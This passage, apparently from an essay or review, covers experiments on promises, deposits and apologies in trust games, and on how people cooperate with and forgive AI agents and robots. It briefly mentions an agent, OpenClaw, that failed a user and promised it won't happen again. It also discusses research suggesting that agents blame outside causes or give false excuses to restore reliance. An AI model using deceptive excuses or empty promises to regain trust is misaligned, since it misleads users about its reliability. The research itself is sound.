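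Chat helped partly because it made people more lenient and forgiving. Partners also told each other what they had seen. If both are honest, this can settle the disagreements about who defected first that make contrite tit-for-tat fail.

### Putting money behind a promise

When a promise alone is too weak, Ben can hand over a deposit that he loses if he cheats. In the trust game, any deposit above $4 is enough if someone can observe Ben's choice, because he gains $4 by keeping the money.

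Suppose instead that only Ann's payoff is visible, and that she receives the deposit, D, whenever the game leaves her with nothing. Ben then loses D one time in six even when he rolls honestly. He earns 10 − D/6 by rolling and 14 − D by cheating, so rolling earns him more only if D is above $4.80. With a deposit of $6, he earns $9 by rolling and $8 by cheating. Ann gets $6 even if he cheats, more than the $5 she would get by staying out. Ben loses an average of $1 to bad luck when he rolls, but he still does much better than the $5 he would get if she refused to deal with him.

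Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested refundable deposits in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*. Members of a group could agree to contribute to a shared benefit and pay a deposit, which they got back if they contributed. When an agreement failed to form, cooperation fell.

The models show a similar pattern, since the most successful players in a lasting agreement defect once it ends. People have another reason to defect when someone refuses to put down a refundable deposit, because the refusal probably reveals that this person doesn't expect to get it back, and the others then have little reason to contribute. Asking for a deposit is therefore risky, since a refusal may leave the group more suspicious than if nobody had asked.

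### Apologies that cost something

In the models, an offender who apologises must give up at least roughly what they withheld. People also seem to judge apologies by what the offender gives up. When Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested their theory on people, victims judged an apology that involved a sacrifice, such as compensation, to be more sincere than one that didn't. Komiya and colleagues report that the result held in seven countries. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which amends that involved a sacrifice engaged the regions people use to think about what others intend.

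People may judge an apology sincere and still decide not to go on cooperating. Komiya and colleagues came closer to measuring that decision by asking 51 American and 50 Japanese students whether they would stay friends with someone who had, for example, borrowed a book and stained it. The students rated four responses from 1 to 7: doing nothing, saying sorry, replacing the book without a word, and doing both. Compared with doing nothing, each of the other three raised their willingness by the following number of standard deviations.

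| | American students | Japanese students |
|---|---|---|
| Apology only | 1.69 | 2.64 |
| Compensation only | 1.63 | 1.22 |
| Both | 3.08 | 5.46 |

An apology and compensation did more together than either did alone. Compensation shows that the offender is willing to bear a loss, but without an apology it is unclear whether they think they did anything wrong. For the Japanese students, a new book alone did less than half as much as an apology alone.

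These effects are probably overestimates, because the students only imagined the offence and each rated all four responses in the same order, which invites comparison. The pattern of the effects is more informative than their size. Komiya and colleagues expected compensation to matter more where people move often, as Americans do. The effect of compensation differed between the countries only at marginal significance, but within each country, compensation was also better at appeasing people who had moved often than people who had not. In a further experiment, the researchers varied how often players changed partners in an economic game, and compensation did more to keep victims in the relationship when partners changed often. The evidence that apologies work better in stable relationships was weaker, and clear only in the comparison between countries.

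### When the offence was deliberate

An offender can use an apology to tell the victim that the harm was an accident, which is useful only if the victim doesn't already know. Fischbacher and Utikal (2013, *On the Acceptance of Apologies*) studied this in a laboratory game where victims could punish the person who had harmed them. Offenders mostly apologised when they feared punishment and when their intentions were hard to read. In ambiguous cases, offenders who apologised were punished less than those who stayed silent.

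When an offence was clearly intentional, victims punished offenders more if they apologised than if they said nothing. One would expect this if victims treat an apology as a claim about the offender's intentions. When they can see that the claim is false, the offender has added a lie to the original harm.

People forgive less readily than the forgiver in the models who accepts every apology. They check the apology against what they know about the act. When an offender's intentions are hard to see, a cheat can still gain from an apology that requires no sacrifice, but this is also when an honest offender most needs to apologise.

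### Apologies from companies

Companies apologise to far more people than a laboratory can study, and some have let researchers vary what they send. *The Power of Apology* (Abeler and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment with a firm that sold goods on eBay in Germany. The firm asked customers who had left neutral or negative ratings to withdraw them, and offered some an apology and others 2.50 or 5 euros. About 45 per cent withdrew their rating after an apology, but fewer than a quarter did so for money.

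In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment with 1.5 million Uber riders. Riders who had arrived late received an apology by email, a $5 coupon, both or neither, and the researchers measured how much they spent afterwards. An apology alone had little effect on spending, while a coupon increased it.

The Uber result is the more relevant of the two to what stabilises cooperation, because riders who use the service again risk another late arrival. This makes their decision much more like Ann's when she decides whether to cooperate with Ben in the next round. Withdrawing a rating takes a minute and exposes the customer to no further loss, so a few kind words may be reason enough to do it, and cash offered in exchange can look like a bribe.

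It also shows that free apologies did worse than sending nothing when the same riders had several bad trips and received several apologies. Apologies that promised to do better were especially likely to backfire. A promise to improve raises expectations, so the next late trip is also a broken promise. Riders can't see how hard the company is trying, but they can count its apologies, and they behave a little like the forgiver who accepts just one.

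Apologies can also fail because they alert people to a problem they hadn't noticed. In the models, both players know when someone has defected, but customers often don't notice that anything has gone wrong. Jenkins, Steffel and Fombelle (2026), in *When Apologizing to Customers Hurts More Than It Helps*, draw on research that includes a large field study with a food delivery company. Apologising to customers who were unaware of a problem could reduce their satisfaction, trust and repeat business. Apologising was safer when customers already knew about the failure or had complained.

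Jenkins and colleagues advise managers to consider both what the customer knows and their own legal and ethical duties. The duties matter because a company guided only by sales figures would admit only the failures its customers had already discovered. Customers would then be unable to tell whether a company had a good record or was hiding a bad one.

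## How people respond when an AI agent talks and makes promises

Non-binding promises help people cooperate partly because people feel bad about breaking them, and perhaps because cooperative people are more likely to make them. Neither reason necessarily applies to an AI agent. People may feel no guilt about cheating one, and they may doubt that its promise is evidence of what it will do. Even when nobody can send messages, people tend to cooperate less with a machine than with a person in the same game, a tendency researchers call the machine penalty.

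### Trusting machines and letting them down

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments that paired people with either another person or an AI agent. People expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person, but they returned its cooperation less often than a person's. Bahador Bahrami, a neuroscientist and one of the researchers, said people "are fine with letting the machine down" in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*.

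The clearest evidence for this comes from a trust game in which the first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so taking the 100 can't be a precaution against being cheated.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), ran this game and a prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier research. Each person played once, without chat. The researchers set the AI to cooperate as often as people in the same role had.

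| Share who cooperated | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player, trust game | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Second player, trust game | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Americans were as willing to trust an AI as a person, but less than half as likely to return an AI's trust as a person's. At that rate, an AI in the first role would earn about 24 points on average by trusting an American, less than the 30 it could get by ending the game. In Japan, it would earn about 39.

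Guilt may explain the difference, since people who feel little of it have less reason to stay honest. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 2.5 for Japanese participants.

The results don't show that the penalty is absent in Japan. Second players there still cooperated 10 points less with the AI, and with fewer than 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss a real difference of that size. There is stronger evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States, at least for the trust game.

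In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT make decisions for a real participant, who kept the earnings. This removed one possible reason for exploiting a machine, the belief that nobody loses by it. The 2,905 people in the main experiment each played five games. When they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other person, 62 per cent trusted their partner in the trust game, compared with 74 per cent when the person decided. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was 49 per cent with ChatGPT and 56 per cent with a person. People also offered less when dividing money if they knew ChatGPT was deciding.

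Participants in the 2021 experiments had trusted the AI, but these participants expected less kindness from ChatGPT than from a person. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports that ChatGPT usually made cooperative choices, so their caution was mostly unnecessary.

When participants couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a known person, even though they expected others to be using ChatGPT. Petrova suggests that laws requiring companies to disclose AI involvement, such as the European Union's AI Act, might therefore reduce cooperation. But the experiment may exaggerate the effect of disclosure. Participants who knew when ChatGPT was involved gave one answer for a person and another for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. Participants also played each game only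 once, so they couldn't find out that a partner had hidden ChatGPT's involvement and react to it.

Experience with a machine doesn't necessarily lead people to cooperate with it as much as they would with a person. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of three partners, described as a person, a rule-based program and an LLM. All three were GPT-4 Turbo, and players couldn't exchange messages with them. People cooperated in 54 per cent of rounds with the supposed person and in about 48 per cent with each supposed machine. The sample is small, and men accounted for most of the difference.

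The label seems to matter less in groups where people can't single out the machine. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when people saw only anonymous group totals, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the partners' labels didn't. A review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), calls the machine penalty a recurring finding but concludes that AI doesn't consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

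### Promises before a single game

A promise from a machine could increase cooperation by making people expect the machine to cooperate, or by making them feel they owe it something.

A 2019 experiment in Pisa tested whether a promise makes people more trusting. All 162 participants played Ann's role in Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game. Their partner was a lifelike humanoid robot, a box with lights, or an actress whose recorded voice both machines used. The partner spoke a message from the original experiment that either did or did not contain a promise to roll the die.

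More people trusted the two machines, the robot (80 per cent) and the box (77 per cent), than the actress (60 per cent). On average, a promise made no clear difference with any of the three, but it did seem to matter to people who rated their partner as fairly human. Among them, everyone trusted the robot after a promise, compared with 85 per cent after an empty message. For the actress, 86 per cent did so after a promise and 53 per cent after an empty message. A promise from the box had no effect.

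This is weak evidence that a machine has to seem human for its promise to count. The groups averaged only about 14 people, and people rated their partner after the game, so their choices may have influenced their ratings. The actress was also an unusual human partner, because she had to recite fixed lines without facial expression.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested whether promises also discourage people from exploiting a machine. Their 1,152 participants played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. They knew whether their partner was a person or a machine, and the pair exchanged messages twice before choosing. Each machine was an LLM agent with one of three personas. Selfish agents pursued only their own interest, cooperative agents tried to help the human, and fair agents balanced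 their own interest against the common interest, giving slightly more weight to their own.

Only the fair agents got as much cooperation from people as human partners did. People cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents, and about a full standard deviation less with selfish ones.

All three kinds of agent often agreed with people to cooperate, and the cooperative agents always kept their word. The effect sizes that Wang and colleagues report imply that fair agents broke about one promise in ten, and selfish agents about seven in ten. This means people cooperated less with agents that always kept their promises than with agents that sometimes broke them.

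This can happen because Ann earns more by defecting in a single game even if she is certain that her partner will cooperate. A believable promise removes her fear of being cheated, but she is still tempted to cheat. Guilt may hold her back when her partner is a person, but she may not feel much guilt towards an agent that will help her whatever she does.

Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve to the results for all three kinds of agent, relating people's cooperation to how often an agent broke its promises. Judging by its coefficients, cooperation peaks when an agent breaks about 18 per cent of its promises. It would be a mistake to build unreliable agents on this basis, because the three kinds of agent also differed in how they communicated and reasoned, and the researchers did not vary promise-breaking on its own.

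People's beliefs about what was normal may matter more. After the games, participants could earn a bonus by correctly estimating how often others in their situation had cooperated. Those who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates. Among those who had played with cooperative agents, some expected others to cooperate in return and some expected them to take advantage of the agents. These estimates predicted people's own cooperation better than anything else in the survey, although people who had defected may have assumed that others did the same.

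### Chatting before a repeated game

People have less to gain from exploiting a partner who can respond in the next round. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people at two British laboratories play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each. After every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing.

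Of the 234 people, 180 played with the LLM GPT-5.2, which began each game with no memory of earlier ones. They knew their partner was an AI chatbot. Some could not chat with it, some could chat once before each game, and some could chat before every round. The remaining 54 people played with one another and could chat before every round.

| Partner and chat | People cooperated in the first round | People cooperated in all rounds |
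|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 58% | 49% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 92% | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 89% | 85% |
| Person, chat before every round | 83% | 76% |

A single chat increased cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further chats added almost nothing. The AI cooperated in the first round of roughly 90% or more of games, with or without chat, so the increase came from people cooperating more.

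The payoffs help to explain why one chat was enough. Over five rounds, someone who cooperates until the partner defects earns 150 points with a partner who does the same, and 68 with a partner who always defects. Someone who always defects earns 105 and 85 against the same two partners. Anyone who thinks the partner is more than 27 per cent likely to be the cooperative kind can therefore expect to earn more by cooperating.

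GPT-5.2 mostly cooperated first and then copied its partner's last move, so people who always defected gave up about 45 points a game. A chat could persuade them that the AI would return their cooperation, and that belief was reason enough to cooperate, even if they felt no obligation to the AI. In Wang and colleagues' games, however, someone who believed an agent's promise could still earn more by cheating the agent.

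Anwar and Georgalos found no sign of a machine penalty among people who could chat. People cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person, a marginally significant difference that shrank to 3 points in the last three games. But no human pairs played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether talking removed a penalty or there was none to begin with. Anwar and Georgalos also cite Crandall and colleagues (2018), who found that even pre-programmed messages from a machine roughly doubled mutual cooperation and brought it close to the level of human pairs.

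The groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, and the other two groups played in Birmingham. Location probably doesn't explain the effect of chat, because the human pairs in Birmingham cooperated much more than the people there who played with the AI without chat.

Repeated chat can raise cooperation more when both players are people. In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, whose design Anwar and Georgalos adopted, chatting before every round raised cooperation by 11 points compared with chatting once. Players in that experiment had misunderstandings to clear up because they received noisy signals of each other's moves, whereas both sides saw every move correctly in the games with GPT-5.2.

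### How people treated the AI and each other

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies best matched people's moves. Without chat, about 40 per cent of people always defected, and another 40 per cent followed grim trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for good. After a single chat, hardly anyone always defected, and 56 per cent followed grim trigger.

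Among people who could chat before every round, 40 per cent of those partnered with the AI cooperated unconditionally and none played tit-for-tat. Of those partnered with another person, 15 per cent cooperated unconditionally and 40 per cent played tit-for-tat.

If these estimates are right, people were less guarded with an AI they could talk to. But the strategies differ only in how they respond to a defection, and only about 16 per cent of rounds in the chat games with the AI followed one. Some people who appear to cooperate unconditionally may never have had a reason to retaliate.

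People also discussed payoffs and credibility more with the AI than with each other. When they could chat before every round, about 14 per cent of their contributions to chats with the AI concerned payoffs and 12 per cent concerned credibility, compared with about 6 and 2 per cent when the partner was human. Chats between people were much shorter, often just a word or two. The AI's long messages may have encouraged longer replies, and people had two minutes to chat with the AI but only 40 seconds with each other.

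According to Anwar and Georgalos, participants kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only half their threats to punish. However, these figures combine messages from people and GPT-5.2, and most of the relevant messages came from GPT-5.2. In the games with chat before every round, people made only about 14 of roughly 560 threats. The 50 per cent figure comes from 108 threats in those games that were followed by a defection, so it mainly describes GPT-5.2. The 98 per cent figure for keeping promises to cooperate if the partner cooperated also mainly describes GPT-5.2.

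The published numbers give a rough estimate of how often people kept their own promises. Those who chatted once before each game made a promise in about 190 of these chats and defected in the first round of about 43 games. Even if all those defections broke promises to cooperate, people kept at least 77 per cent of their promises in the first round. That is a high rate for promises to a machine, but keeping them was also in people's interest, because GPT-5.2 would return their cooperation.

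### Whether people feel committed to a machine

People might keep a promise to a machine because they feel bound by it, even if they would deny owing a machine anything. *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* (Michael and Salice, 2016) distinguishes strict commitment from a sense of commitment. A strict commitment is an obligation that Ann takes on by giving Ben an assurance, which he acknowledges. Ann has a sense of commitment if she is motivated to do something partly because she believes Ben expects it of her.

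People can feel committed to a partner without having made a promise, even if the partner couldn't understand one. Michael and Salice describe a man who picks up a ball while tidying the living room. His dog runs over, ready to play, and he feels he ought to throw the ball, although he hadn't intended to play.

Michael and Salice suggest that such feelings grow with repetition, with how much one party relies on the other, and with the effort that party has put in. Suppose two colleagues take their coffee break together every day. If one doesn't turn up, she will feel more need to explain herself after two years of this than after two weeks, and more still if the other climbed five flights of stairs to meet her. They hope that robots designed with these factors in mind could, for example, motivate patients to take their pills.

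This is a proposal, not an experimental result. It is close to Charness and Dufwenberg's notion of guilt, which depends on how much Ben thinks he is letting Ann down. Someone who thinks a machine expects nothing, or can't be disappointed, would have little reason to feel guilt or commitment.

Wang and colleagues' single games test this sense of commitment better than repeated games do, because breaking a promise always earned more in them and the partner could not retaliate. People generally broke promises to agents more often than promises to other people, which suggests that they felt less bound by promises to agents. They might still feel more committed to an agent they had worked with every day for a year. The repeated games with GPT-5.2 didn't test this either, because people got a new copy of their partner after five rounds on average.

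### Promises that ChatGPT writes for people

An AI can also write a promise that one person makes to another. Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in times of AI*, tested this with 1,082 people in Britain in a version of the same trust game with smaller payoffs. In one group, nobody could send messages. In another, people in Ben's role could write to their partner. In a third, they could write their own message or pick one of five promises written by ChatGPT, and both players knew this. ChatGPT's promises were hard to recognise as AI writing because the researchers had chosen ones that at least half the people in an earlier test thought a human had written.

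| | No messages | Own messages | Own or ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann goes in | 42% | 56% | 51% |
| Ben rolls | 46% | 66% | 76% |
| Ben promises to roll | – | 56% | 82% |
| Ann goes in after a promise | – | 62% | 57% |
| Ann goes in without a promise | – | 49% | 27% |
| Ben rolls after promising | – | 79% | 78% |
| Ben rolls without promising | – | 49% | 64% |

Many more people made a promise when they could use one written by ChatGPT, and nine in ten of those who promised did so instead of writing their own. People who used ChatGPT's promises kept them as reliably as people who wrote their own. Bogliacino and colleagues found no sign that untrustworthy people were the keenest to leave the promising to ChatGPT, although they had expected this.

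When promising became easier, the share of people who rolled rose by 10 percentage points, although the increase was only just statistically significant, and promises stayed as reliable as before. This suggests that promises change what people do. If they only revealed who was going to cooperate anyway, making it easier to promise should not have increased cooperation, and the additional promises should have been less reliable. The ready-made promises that Charness and Dufwenberg tested were much less effective, perhaps because ChatGPT's were more elaborate and looked like something a person had written.

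However, promises became less useful for predicting who would roll. Among people who wrote their own messages, those who promised were 30 percentage points more likely to roll than those who did not. When ChatGPT's promises were available, the gap was 14 points. People also became more suspicious of silence. Of the 32 people who sent nothing when they could have picked a ready-made promise, only nine were trusted.

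In this experiment, a person chose each promise, decided whether to keep it and could feel guilty about breaking it. When an autonomous agent breaks a promise it wrote itself, nobody has to feel guilty, so the reliability of ChatGPT's promises here isn't evidence about promises from such agents.

### Why the findings differ, and what they leave out about repair

The difference between the fear of being cheated and the temptation to cheat explains much of the disagreement between these experiments. In a single game, people are tempted to cheat even if they are sure that the machine will cooperate, and guilt towards machines seems too weak to stop many of them, at least in the United States. In a repeated game, cooperation can be in their own interest, so believing that the machine will respond in kind may be enough to make them cooperate.

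Playing repeated rounds without chat was not enough to stabilise cooperation, either for the 30 people who played with GPT-4 Turbo or for those who played with GPT-5.2. They could have learned from the AI's moves that it would return their cooperation, but many never gave it the chance to do so. In a chat, people can learn this before the first move.

People cooperated with fair agents and with GPT-5.2 even though they knew these were machines, so disclosure alone doesn't prevent cooperation. It probably matters most when people have nothing else to judge the agent by, as when ChatGPT made decisions for someone else without communicating. The AI that Americans exploited in the trust game also differed greatly from GPT-5.2. It couldn't talk and only reproduced the average behaviour of other people, whereas GPT-5.2 could explain what it would do and then usually did it.

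GPT-5.2's reliability also limits what the experiment can show about repairing cooperation. Cooperation broke down in 27 per cent of the games with one chat and 32 per cent of those with chat before every round, and the person defected first in most of these games. The AI defected first in only about 20 of the 882 games with chat. The experiment didn't randomly change either player's moves, so the AI never had to explain an accidental defection.

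When a person defected in the experiment and the players could not chat, GPT-5.2 nearly always retaliated. Its retaliation lasted 2.4 rounds on average and often continued until the game ended. When the players could chat before every round, retaliation lasted only 0.85 rounds on average, so talking may have helped people win back the AI's cooperation. In Summer Yue's case, it was the agent, OpenClaw, that had failed her, and she had to decide whether its apology was a good enough reason to let it back into her inbox.

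## How people respond when an AI agent apologises

Summer Yue could have thought OpenClaw's apology was good, said that she trusted the agent again, or given it back access to her inbox. These reactions need not occur together. In the models, forgiveness means that the victim plays another round, so only giving back access would count. Many experiments measure only how people rate the apology or whether they say they trust the agent, which a questionnaire can capture.

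The trust people report can even contradict the trust they show in their behaviour. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people playing a game with a robot showed more trust in it when it had a modern synthetic voice than when it had its default voice, but in questionnaires they reported trusting it more with the default voice.

### Which apologies people prefer

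Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot let down a fictional user, Alice. In one, Alice said she liked problem solving and teamwork, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. In another it cited an article that didn't exist, and in a third it got the time of her reservation wrong. Participants then chose one apology from each pair they were shown. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry", the explanatory one added the cause of the error, and the empathic one described the trouble it might have caused. The same correction followed each apology.

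Overall, people liked explanatory apologies best and rote ones least, but the order depended on the mistake. When the AI gave the wrong time, they clearly preferred an explanation. When it gave biased career advice, they preferred an empathetic apology, and some thought the explanation, which mentioned biases in the training data, was an excuse. They had no clear preference when it invented an article.

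A good explanation can also be a reason not to rely on the chatbot. After inventing the article, the chatbot explained that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. This honest explanation should lead Alice to expect more invented articles. One participant wrote that they wouldn't be angry about such a mistake but probably wouldn't use the chatbot again, because they would expect it to make another.

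The experiment didn't test whether people would go back to the chatbot. The correction always worked, Alice was always satisfied, and participants had nothing at stake. People who attributed less agency to chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology, so someone can like sympathetic words without believing that the chatbot feels any sympathy.

### Whether people rely on the agent again

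Turel and Cui (2026) measured reliance directly in two experiments, which OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence* summarises. Participants did either an objective task, estimating weights, or a subjective one, rating attractiveness. An AI or a human expert advised them. After giving some accurate advice, the advisor made an obvious error and then either apologised or did nothing.

The researchers compared how much weight people gave to the advice before and after the advisor made an error and apologised. Suppose Ann guesses 60 kg, the advisor suggests 80 kg, and she settles on 74 kg. She has moved 0.7 of the way towards the advice. After the error and apology, this figure fell by an average of 0.45 when the advisor was an AI and 0.34 when it was a human. With those average drops, Ann would settle on 65 kg with the AI and about 67 kg with the human.

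A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore people's reliance on its advice or their confidence in it. Adding a reason to the apology improved reliance, but not confidence, in the weight task, and improved neither in the attractiveness task.

Explanations worked best when they blamed something outside the AI. Some participants read that the tool did not yet support certain features of the image, while others read that the data given to the AI had not included similar images. In the weight task, blaming the data restored more reliance, and blaming outside causes worked better for the AI than for a human expert. OwnYourAI's summary suggests that people assume an AI's competence is fixed. If so, they may expect an AI that admits a limitation to keep making errors, whereas they would expect a person to learn.

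Other research favours accepting blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study with 37 participants, people thought agents that sincerely accepted blame were more likeable, more intelligent and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes apologies that accept blame as a robust choice for robots.

Studies probably disagree partly because they measure different things, since people can like an agent for admitting a fault and still ignore its next piece of advice. The agent's appearance may matter too. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, Kim and Song had 193 people play an investment game with an AI adviser. Ashktorab and colleagues report that the human-like agents restored trust better when they blamed themselves, and the machine-like agents when they blamed something else.

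If an excuse restores reliance whether or not it is true, the finding about blame gives companies a reason to use one whenever an agent makes a mistake. Turel and Cui recommend blaming outside causes in tasks with a right answer, provided the AI isn't designed to seem human. They also accept that a false excuse might sometimes be permissible, for example to keep users calm during high-stakes navigation. But users who know that agents make false excuses would have little reason to believe a true one.

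In a third experiment, Konopka and Wiesche had 261 people use a conversational agent that failed and then tried one of several repairs. It apologised, asked the user where it had gone wrong, showed how much each factor had counted in its decision, or offered alternatives to choose from. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, the two human-like repairs, apologising and asking, restored stated trust about as well as the explanations and alternatives did. But significantly more people kept using the agent after an explanation or alternatives.

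The two approaches would have looked equally good on a questionnaire alone. The explanations may have done more for continued use because they helped people finish the task. People can rephrase a request if they see which word the agent misinterpreted, or pick one of three alternatives, whatever they think of the agent. They seem to welcome being asked for help less. *Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025) found that apologies, explanations and alternatives all increased trust compared with no repair, but that asking the user questions did not.

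### Robots that keep failing

Researchers were testing apologies from robots, with mixed results, before LLM chatbots became common. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust, three in which they didn't and one in which they damaged it.

The same two researchers later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared some form of trust repair with none. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" in an interview (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). An apology may still do a lot of good or harm in some situations, but the average effect gives little reason to expect much from an apology alone.

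Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In another experiment by Esterwood and Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored its trustworthiness, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). Esterwood pointed out that a robot that has really improved may never get the chance to show it; accepting only one apology loses good partners in the same way.

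Promises are the riskiest way to repair trust when the fault may return. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites one experiment in which a robot's promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that promised and then failed again lost more trust than one that had offered no response. Uber's riders reacted similarly to repeated apologies. OpenClaw's "It won't happen again" was such a promise, and Yue had no way of knowing whether the agent could keep it.

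Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed during three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or moved its arm without having gripped the piece. Some robots carried on without comment. Others apologised and said that something might have gone wrong. A third kind named the fault, apologised and corrected it where necessary. People rated both kinds of apologetic robot above the silent one, even though the vaguer kind left any repair to them.

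Three failures of the same type lowered people's ratings of the robot less than three different failures. The models imply the opposite for a partner who apologises and then repeats the offence, since a faker behaves that way. People probably saw the robot's repeated failure as a fault they could learn to work around rather than as evidence of bad faith. If they react the same way to an AI agent's defections, an agent that always cheats in the same way might get away with more cheating.

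### Whether a chatbot can apologise at all

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) describe telling Microsoft Copilot that one of its earlier answers had cost them $130, without saying what the answer was about. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this could be, and that it wanted to help make things right. The philosophers argue that such apologies are empty, however well worded.

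Magnus and colleagues start from the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the weightiest apologies, which include accepting responsibility, committing to reform, and feeling sorrow or guilt. But many human apologies also lack some of these features, so Magnus and colleagues need a further argument to show that a chatbot cannot apologise at all.

Part of that argument concerns language. Apologising is an act, like a judge delivering a verdict, and not just a description. An apology also expresses speakers' attitudes about themselves. Chatbots say "I" because their training text is full of it, but repeating other people's first-person sentences doesn't produce first-person beliefs. If Ben hears Ann say "I am angry", he concludes that she is angry, not that he is.

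Magnus and colleagues argue that a user who pretends a chatbot has apologised usually learns nothing beyond the pretence, because an apology is about the speaker. Pretence works well enough for factual statements. A friend can use Orion's belt to direct someone to a star even if neither of them believes in Orion, because they are interested in the sky. In the same way, a user can treat a chatbot's statement as testimony and learn something about the world.

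The rest of the argument is moral. When Ann accepts Ben's apology, she assumes that he is accountable for what he did and can credibly commit to behaving differently. Magnus and colleagues think chatbots can't make the plans or sustain the relationships that this requires. Many of the chatbots they discuss kept no memory of a conversation once the user closed it. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, justifiably or not. They say that even if a chatbot did better after apologising, this would not show that the apology had expressed a decision to change.

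The point about memory is weaker for an agent like OpenClaw, which can write a new rule into its memory and may act on it later. More importantly, an apology can be informative without remorse, because a user deciding whether to rely on an agent again needs to know what it will do next. If an agent apologises after every failure, the user learns nothing about that from an apology, just as Ben learned nothing when every defector apologised. But if it apologises only when it believes it has fixed the cause, and is right nine times out of ten, the chance of a repeat after an apology is at most one in ten, as long as its fixes hold.

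Magnus and colleagues concede much of this. They write that an AI could convey useful information if it apologised more profusely for worse mistakes, or refused to apologise when it had done nothing wrong. A better chatbot might also credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors.

The expression of remorse may not be what helps, though, because "I found the cause and changed the rule" would tell the user just as much without the word "sorry", and the user could check it. Remorseful wording may also mislead people about who is responsible for the failure. According to the philosophical argument, then, a machine's apology could help cooperation, but only if the apology is selective and someone can compare it with what the machine does afterwards.

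### When the agent breaks its word on purpose

A partner who defects gains by it, unlike an advisor that misjudges a weight, so the victim has to consider whether the partner will defect again. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) comes closer to this situation. After a partner had led people into a hazard, it explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation repaired every aspect of trustworthiness that the researchers measured. The second repaired people's view of the partner's ability, but not of its benevolence or integrity. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

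The most relevant experiment is an older one, *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), in which 82 people played ten rounds of a competitive shooting game against a small humanoid robot. Before the third round, the robot promised not to use a power-up that would immobilise the player for 15 seconds, but then used it anyway. With some players it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and with others it celebrated. After the round, it either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied having pressed the button.

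In the next round, the players could immobilise the robot in return.

| Share who immobilised the robot | Robot apologised | Robot denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot had said it was a mistake | 14% | 29% |
| Robot had celebrated | 30% | 60% |

Players were half as likely to retaliate by immobilising the robot after an apology as after a denial, even when the robot had clearly meant to break its promise. Retaliating usually meant giving up points, because immobilising the robot earned players about 58 points on average, while the other power-up on offer earned about 90. Every robot gave either an apology or a denial, so the experiment can't show whether apologising was better than saying nothing.

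Players whose robot had celebrated and then denied everything retaliated most, but their trust ratings in the questionnaires did not differ significantly from those of any other group. Players whose robot had celebrated and then apologised were more convinced that it had lied to them, probably because it admitted breaking its promise. The highest average trust rating, from players whose robot had apologised for a mistake, was only 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

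The anger also passed quickly. When players could choose a power-up in two later rounds, they chose to immobilise the celebrating robot about 19 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the robot that had blamed a mistake. By then the robot had kept its word for several rounds, so its behaviour may have mattered more than what it had said.

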